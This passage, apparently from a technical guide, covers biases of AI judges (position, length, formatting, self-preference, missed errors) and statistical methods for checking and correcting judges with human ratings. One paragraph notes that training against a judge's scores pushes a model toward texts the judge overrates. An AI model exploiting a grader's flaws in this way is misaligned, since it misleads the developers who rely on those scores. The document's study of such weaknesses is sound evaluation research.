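Random error alone cannot make a judge reverse its choice on more than 50% of pairs when the order of the texts is swapped. If a judge picks X with probability $p$ in either order, it picks the same position twice with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about four families of older open models, which reversed their choice on 55.4% of pairs. These judges mostly chose the first text, but others favor the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 908 pairs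 of news summaries. It chose the second text both times in 794 pairs and the first text both times in one.

Calling a tie when the two orders give different verdicts can also hide a preference that the formula captures. With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the judge picks X with probability 0.92 when X comes first and 0.18 when it comes second. The most likely verdicts in the two orders conflict, but the average probability, 0.55, still favours X. In this model, the average is above one half whenever $d$ is positive.

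Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the effect of counting conflicting verdicts as ties. On MT-Bench, where human raters often call ties, the rule raised five judges' agreement with human raters by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. If the judge's provider makes probabilities available, averaging them, as Wang and colleagues did, is the better choice.

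Scoring each text alone avoids this problem, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores still depend on the order in which a rubric lists its criteria and possible scores. It proposes averaging over a balanced set of orders. In a test with *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting judges, reordering the rubric lowered one text's average score from 9.5 to 2.0. The toolkit had singled out this text, so such a large drop is presumably rare.

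### Length

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, and a model trained on their preferences can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Agreement with human votes doesn't reveal this shortcut, because the votes also correlate with surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench from surface features alone in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

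The best-known correction for length comes from AlpacaEval, which compares each model with a baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

To remove the effect of length, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ is

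$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general gap in strength between the models. The middle term accounts for length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so an already long answer gains little from more words. The last term accounts for prompt difficulty, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt and $\psi$ is how much difficulty affects each model.

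After fitting the formula, the program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose two models are equally strong, the prompt favours neither, $\phi$ is 1, and $m$'s answer is longer by one standard deviation. The formula gives $m$ a 68% chance of winning with the length term and 50% without it.

The length correction narrowed GPT-4's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, and the resulting ranking matched Chatbot Arena's more closely. But the formula doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a user wants a thorough report and the longer one wins because it is more complete, the correction removes part of a real advantage.

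Soumik separated length from completeness more directly, by lengthening 50 answers to about 2.8 times their size without adding facts. Three of the five judges favoured the padded answers. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but -0.04 for GPT-4o and -0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When he instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they can all recognise a more complete answer.

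Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including these five. Across pairs of MT-Bench answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was always below 0.011. Soumik's test is more convincing because it holds the facts constant. The MT-Bench answers also differ in quality, which can hide an effect of length.

A bias correction that helps one judge can make another less accurate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers that differed in length. When the correct answer was longer, a correction for length bias raised one model's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% but lowered another's from 83.7% to 46.6%. It is safer to measure whether a judge favors long or short answers before correcting it.

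### Formatting and confident wording

Most of the judges Soumik tested rewarded headings and lists even when the content was the same. He calculated this bias score the same way as the one for length, but compared formatted text with plain prose. The score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Some preference for formatted text could be legitimate, since people may find it easier to read. The human sample is tiny, but the upper end of the judges' range is hard to explain by readability.

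Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik also recommends giving all texts the same format before judging, which removes the cause of the bias but can damage a text that depends on its layout. This may have happened to Elicit's research reports.

Judges often fail to notice when confident wording overstates the evidence. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven judges whether the claims went further than the evidence. Human annotators had established which edits changed the correct answer. The judges changed their verdict after only about 32% of those edits, and kept it after 94.5% of the others.

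They were 12 percentage points better at noticing when a claim had been made wider than when it had been made more confident. Changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" widens a claim, while changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" makes it more confident. Telling the model that writes the text to be accurate may not help, since Chen and colleagues found that this instruction narrowed the scope of claims but made them sound more certain. A checklist could at least direct the judge to the problem by asking separately whether each claim keeps the doubts expressed in its source.

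### Familiar text

Judges also favour text written by their own model or a related one. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them.

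Let $r_{kj}$ be the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 the best. The bias of judge $j$ is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

If a judge ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is 2 places. The bias averaged 1.22 places over all judges and questions, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

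Each judge's seven outsiders include another model from the same company. If related models also favour each other, the true bias is somewhat larger than measured.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour answers from models in their own family. They used two sizes of model from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), so that no judge assessed its own answers. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. It would have been simpler but misleading to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

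Judges seem to favor answers from their own family partly because they prefer text they find predictable. They assigned about twice the probability per token to these answers as to others. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though this correlation doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training also influence self-preference.

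The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on text from a related source. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had generated the training text, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when the text came from a different series. But you can't always tell from a model's name whose text it was trained on. A panel of judges from several families depends less on any one relationship between a judge and a model, as long as no family dominates the panel. In the tests by Awuni and colleagues, changing the mix of families changed the winner, or whether there was one, in 18.5% of pairs.

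### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what a judge misses by planting errors in a text. *FLAWS* (2025) plants them in whole scientific papers and requires five models to point to the faulty passage. This is stricter than asking whether a paper contains an error, since a model could answer that question perfectly by always saying yes.

Judges tend to find planted false statements more easily than omissions. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), the judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one. In reports whose errors experts had marked, most judges counted too many errors when there were fewer than six and too few when there were more. The worst reports therefore looked better than they were, which is a problem when judging long documents, where errors accumulate.

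In a test with MAWILE, a judge detected none of the planted violations of formatting rules, though it was much better at detecting unmet requirements.

Often the judge misses an error because it can't see the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that its sources didn't contain the cost, although one of them gave a range. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs, but it caught the error when it also saw the sources.

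Three judges scored 57 to 59% in balanced accuracy without the source and 78 to 80% with it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty statements that a judge flags and the share of correct ones that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 50%. The most expensive judge did worse without the source than the cheapest judge did with it, despite costing at least ten times as much.

Long sources need not be a serious obstacle. Judges given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% of the errors that judges found with the whole source. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall, the share of errors found, by only 2 to 5 points.

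Adding a reference can do harm, however. When judges checked news summaries against the article, a correct reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought. A judge may treat any difference from the reference as an error, even though many different summaries are acceptable. This may also help explain why references did so little for most of the documents in LongJudgeBench. (Kumar and colleagues had written down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested held. Their measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them.)

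*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by planting eight kinds of clinical error in the work of AI agents that use patient records. Judges needed the data from the records to catch errors that were not visible in the final answer. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped little, and judges specialised in medicine were not necessarily better.

Some newer judges can look up evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, compared five of them and found uneven gains on tests of human preference. This is unsurprising, since looking up evidence helps a judge check a date but not decide which of two essays people will enjoy more.

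### Consistent judges that are wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a study from September 2026, two small judges each scored 300 answers three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent but agreed less with people.

The two judges' scores had correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 with the human scores. If the judges had nothing in common except their agreement with the human scores, the expected correlation between them would be about $0.28 \times 0.34 = 0.10$. It was 0.53, so most of their agreement comes from preferences or mistakes that they share with each other but not with people.

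The nine raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so unreliable human ratings are not the cause. This correlation is much higher than in other studies, perhaps because the answers were easy to tell apart. The answers came from a very small model and averaged 130 characters, so the exact figures may not apply to long reports.

Norman and colleagues found the same problem in a judge that compares pairs of texts. They measured order bias in 21 judges and consistency across repeated runs in some of them. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency, at 0.992, but also the strongest order bias. It chose the text in the same position 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

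### Judges as training rewards

Developers also use judges' scores as rewards in training, which teaches a model to write texts that score well. A judge that agreed with people before training can then become less reliable, because training favours the texts that the judge overrates, even if they were rare in the original test. Kumar and colleagues measured a similar effect without training, by having a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, and the loss grew with each round, whereas a model told to revise without feedback reached 87%. Training can use a judge's feedback on far more texts, so developers need to compare the judge with people again on what the trained model writes.

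## Using a few human ratings to check and correct a judge

A judge's agreement with human raters varies so much between tasks that other people's tests can't show how well it will grade a new kind of text, so a team has to collect some human ratings of its own. The team can also use these ratings to correct the judge's average scores, though this often saves less human work than the team might hope.

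### Designing the check

The texts people rate should be a random sample of those the judge will grade, with the same kinds of prompts, systems and lengths. Adding very bad texts would raise agreement between the judge and the raters without making the judge more useful. Ideally, at least three people rate each text independently, so that the team can also measure how closely the raters agree with one another. The raters need the same information as the judge, but they shouldn't see its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which biases people's labels towards that verdict.

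Teams should set aside some of the human-rated texts for a final test, because they usually try several prompts and the best one wins partly by luck. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could replace a human rater on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompting technique, and in 95 when passing with any of up to five techniques was enough. Better prompts probably explain some of the gain, but more attempts also give a judge more chances to pass by luck. A team with 150 rated texts might use 50 to choose the judge and the prompt, then test that choice once on the other 100.

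The team can then report the judge's agreement with the human raters and its 95% interval, the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones, and the raters' agreement with each other. It should report these separately for each quality, since a judge can be good at grading one quality and useless at grading another.

### Why five models are too few

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, April 2026) reports how closely a judge matched human raters, but without an interval. Five models interpreted remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers, writing one sentence per remark. Three trained raters scored each of 60 interpretations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as the judge. When scores were averaged by model, the judge's coherence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the human scores, the highest of any of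 its metrics.

The usual way to find an interval for a correlation $r$ is Fisher's transformation, which turns $r$ into a number $z$ with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.67}{0.33} = 0.81$$

The standard error of $z$ is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which for five models is $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$. The 95% interval for $z$ is therefore $0.81 \pm 1.96 \times 0.71$, or -0.58 to 2.20. Converting both ends back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ gives an interval for $r$ from -0.52 to 0.98.

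Fisher's method is for Pearson's correlation. A common approximation for Spearman's multiplies the variance of $z$ by 1.06, which moves the lower end of the interval to -0.55. Neither version is accurate with only five points, but either way the data fit both a judge that ranks models almost perfectly and one that ranks them largely backwards. Han and colleagues report that the correlation is not statistically significant ($p = 0.22$).

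Rating more interpretations per model would make the five averages less noisy, but the correlation would still be calculated from only five points. The table shows how the interval for a correlation of 0.67 narrows with more independent points.

| Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | -0.52 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.55 to 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.59 to 0.74 |

Several texts written for the same prompt are not fully independent, so the formula makes the interval too narrow. A bootstrap can correct for this. A program draws prompts at random with replacement, each with all its texts, and recalculates the correlation. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

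Another problem with the 0.67, besides its interval, is that the judge gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the top score for coherence, so the ranking depends on tiny differences between averages. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to eliminate weak models, because the judge's combined score put the same two models at the bottom as the raters did. This is sensible in general, but a random ranking of five models would put the same two at the bottom one time in ten.

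### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough, which a correlation doesn't settle. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters.

Suppose raters A, B and C and a judge score texts from 1 to 5, and the test leaves out A. The distance to B and C is the square root of the average squared difference from their scores.

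| Text | A | B | C | Judge | A's distance | Judge's distance | At least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.71 | 1.58 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | judge |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | judge |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | both |

Four texts are too few for a test, so suppose there are 100. The judge is closer on 32, A is closer on 28, and they tie on the other 40. The judge is at least as close as A on 72% of texts, and A is at least as close as the judge on 68%.

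Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test gives it an allowance, $\varepsilon$. The judge beats A if its share is significantly higher than A's share minus $\varepsilon$. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. For each text, let $d$ be 1 if A is closer, -1 if the judge is closer and 0 if they are equally close. The average of $d$ is -0.04 and its standard deviation is 0.78, so for experts

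$$t = \frac{-0.04 - 0.2}{0.78/\sqrt{100}} = -3.1$$

and the p-value is about 0.001. The test then leaves out B and C in turn. Suppose their p-values are 0.012 and 0.20. Three comparisons give the judge three chances of a lucky win, so a correction replaces the usual limit of 0.05 with about 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the middle one and 0.027 for the largest. The judge beats A and B but not C. It passes, because it needs to beat only half the raters.

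With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value against A would be 0.037 and the judge would not beat anyone. The allowance can decide the result, so a team should choose it before seeing the data. A judge that passes with an allowance of 0.2 is not much worse than an expert, but it may not be as good as one.

None of the six models tested in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* passed on SummEval or MT-Bench with a plain prompt. Two passed on SummEval when given four graded examples. A small Mistral model passed for one of SummEval's four qualities, consistency, because it gave mostly 5s, as the human raters did. Across all four qualities, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human raters' scores. A judge can pass a test based on closeness by mostly giving the most common score, so a correlation is worth reporting too.

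The test also needs the same people to rate at least 30 texts each. Long reports take so much time to read that each person may manage only a few. Omar and colleagues designed their newer test for this situation. It draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares agreement within the original and altered sets. It repeats this on resampled texts, and the judge passes if it is clear that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04.

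On SummEval, replacing one human rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

The test is too easy to pass when human raters barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement among people fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend at least 0.2. Agreement is lower than that for some long texts, such as HALF-Eval's blog posts. The test also can't detect a bias that people and the judge share, and it favours judges that agree with the majority.

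### Correcting yes-or-no grades

A judge that fails such a test can still be useful if its errors are known. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's reports. Its sensitivity is the share of good reports that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad reports that it rejects, with people deciding which reports are good. If the true share of good reports is $\theta$, the judge accepts the share

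$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true share is $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 - 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 50\%$. If 500 of 1,000 reports are good, the judge accepts 450 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones, for a total of 600, which matches the 0.6 in the formula.

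The team has to estimate the two error rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for this. If people label 100 good and 100 bad reports and the judge grades an unlimited number, the 95% interval in this example is 50% plus or minus about 9 points. But 200 human labels on a random sample of reports would give plus or minus 7 points without any judge.

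The correction can do worse than the labels alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the share of good reports directly. Its advantage, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it still works when the labelled texts have a different mix of good and bad from the texts the judge grades, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both.

That condition often fails when a team reuses error rates from one model to correct another's scores. Suppose model B's reports are also 50% good, but its polished style lowers the judge's specificity from 0.7 to 0.5. The judge then accepts 70% of B's reports. Correcting that rate with the first model's error rates gives $(0.7 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 67\%$. The uncorrected scores put B ahead by 10 points, and the correction increases this false lead to 17.

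*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind in real data. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. A value of 0 means the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often. In one comparison, reusing the error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets error rates differ between groups of texts, but a team still needs some evidence of how they differ.

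Too few labels can also make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction can be just as useless when the judge misses most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that if such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share of cases with defects could be 29 to 56%. If the judge reports none, the true share could be almost anything.

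The correction is safer when the judge is accurate and humans have labelled enough examples of each class. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers. The judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. But every labelled pair included an item from an AI review, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't test whether the error rates are the same when both items come from human reviews.

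### Correcting average scores

Average scores on a scale need a different correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that requires no assumptions about how the judge works. The average human score for all the texts equals the judge's average score plus the average gap between the two (human score minus judge's score). The judge can score thousands of texts, so its average is easy to estimate precisely, and people only have to rate enough texts to estimate the gap.

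Suppose a judge's scores for 5,000 reports average 7.8 out of 10. People rate a random 100 of these and give them 6.6 on average, while the judge gives the same 100 an average of 7.9. The human average is 1.3 lower, so the corrected average for all 5,000 is $7.8 - 1.3 = 6.5$. This is slightly below the human average because, going by the judge's scores, the sample contained slightly better reports than usual.

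A judge that is always two points too generous does no harm here, since the gap removes any constant error. What matters is how much the gap varies from text to text. If it varies more than the human scores themselves, the correction makes the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$. Let $\bar H_n$ and $\bar J_n$ be the average human and judge scores for the $n$ texts that people rated, and $\bar J_N$ the judge's average for the $N$ other texts. The estimate is

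$$\bar H_n + \lambda(\bar J_N - \bar J_n)$$

The estimate is the human average alone when $\lambda = 0$ and the original correction when $\lambda = 1$. For any fixed $\lambda$, it is right on average because $\bar J_N$ and $\bar J_n$ have the same expected value, so their difference averages to zero.

The best weight makes the variance as small as possible. Let $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_J$ be the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and $r$ their Pearson correlation. With unlimited judge scores, $\bar J_N$ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

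$$\frac{\sigma_H^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_H\sigma_J + \lambda^2\sigma_J^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = r\sigma_H/\sigma_J$. Substituting that weight gives

$$\frac{\sigma_H^2(1-r^2)}{n}$$

The mean of $n$ human ratings alone has a variance of $\sigma_H^2/n$. Adding the judge therefore multiplies the number of human ratings needed for the same precision by $1 - r^2$. The table shows how many human ratings, combined with the judge, give the same precision as 100 human ratings alone. The figures for the unweighted version assume that human and judge scores have equal variance.

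| Correlation | Ratings needed, $\lambda = 1$ | Ratings needed, best $\lambda$ | Saving with best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 136 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.69 | 62 | 52 | 48% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 19 | 81% |

The first correlation is HelloEval's for single summaries, and the second is the median in the review of medical studies. Some of these are Spearman correlations, so the savings are approximate. HelloEval's 0.96 for ranking models doesn't apply here, because the formula uses the correlation across single texts. To estimate one system's average score, it uses the correlation across that system's own texts. Gao and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 to 0.39 within systems for GPT-4 judges, which would save only 10 to 15% of the ratings.

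When the number of judge scores is limited, the saving is $r^2/(1 + n/N)$, where $n$ is the number of human ratings and $N$ is the number of judge scores. With ten judge scores for every human rating, a correlation of 0.69 saves 43%, compared with 48% if judge scores were unlimited. A team also has to estimate the weight $\lambda$ from its data, but Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic found that the weighted version was essentially never worse than using human ratings alone.

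This method also works for yes-or-no grades. In the earlier example with 200 random labels, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's is 0.61, and the interval shrinks to plus or minus 5.5 points, compared with 7 for the labels alone and 9 for the error-rate correction. But the human ratings must come from a random sample of the texts being graded, so unlike HelloEval, this method needs new ratings for each model. For a fixed number of ratings, it's better to collect one rating each for many texts than several each for a few, although measuring agreement among raters requires several ratings per text.

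### When a judge can at most halve the ratings

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no grades, no other unbiased method can save more human labels using the same kind of random sample. It also proves a limit that matters for the newest models. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, then $r^2$ is at most 0.5. Even unlimited judge verdicts can then at most halve the number of human labels needed.

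For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gives the correct verdict on 90 of them. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones, so half of its 20 rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones is 0.44, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 44%, even though it is right 90% of the time. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time but wouldn't reduce the number of labels at all.

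In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts exceeded the 50% limit only when the strongest models of the time graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B, on multiple-choice questions. The reduction in labels needed was often well below 50%. Using the judge's probabilities increased the reduction, but not above 50% for models at least as good as the judge.

The main objection to the limit is that judging can be much easier than answering. Checking whether a report cites its sources takes less skill than writing the report. Dorner and colleagues accept this, and say the limit also doesn't apply to specialised judges with plenty of training data or to strong judges grading weaker models. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum saving in human labels rises from half to three quarters. Choosing texts to label by a better method than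 random selection might also help, though the one such method they tested rarely saved more than half the labels for the newest models.

The limit also doesn't apply to comparisons between two closely matched models. Each model wins about half the time, so any judge better than chance is right more often than either model wins. But the savings can still be small. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, $r$ is twice its agreement with people minus 1. Agreement of 70%, about what GPT-4 achieved on closely matched models in MT-Bench, gives $r = 0.4$ and saves 16% of the labels. Saving half the labels would require about 85% agreement.

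### When uncorrected scores are enough

Many developers only want to know which system is better. Uncorrected scores are enough for this if the judge is better than chance, its error rates are the same for every system, and there are plenty of texts. Under these conditions, the judge's errors shrink the gaps between the systems' scores but don't change their order.

A judge that favours one system's style can rank systems in the wrong order, even if it usually agrees with human raters. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that is right 85% of the time could overrate one system by up to 15 points and underrate another by the same amount. In that worst case, only a true difference of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. Errors this lopsided are rare in practice, but the best models often differ by only a few points.

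A small sample of human ratings can show whether a judge's uncorrected scores are safe to use for comparing two systems. Suppose people rate 50 texts from each system on a scale of 1 to 10, and the judge's scores are too high by an average of 1.2 points for system A and 1.0 for system B. The judge's bias then favors A by 0.2 points. If the gaps between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 for each system, the 95% interval for that difference is about -0.4 to 0.8. A is almost certainly better if it leads by 2 points in the judge's scores, but bias could explain a lead of only 0.4, and the team would need more human ratings.
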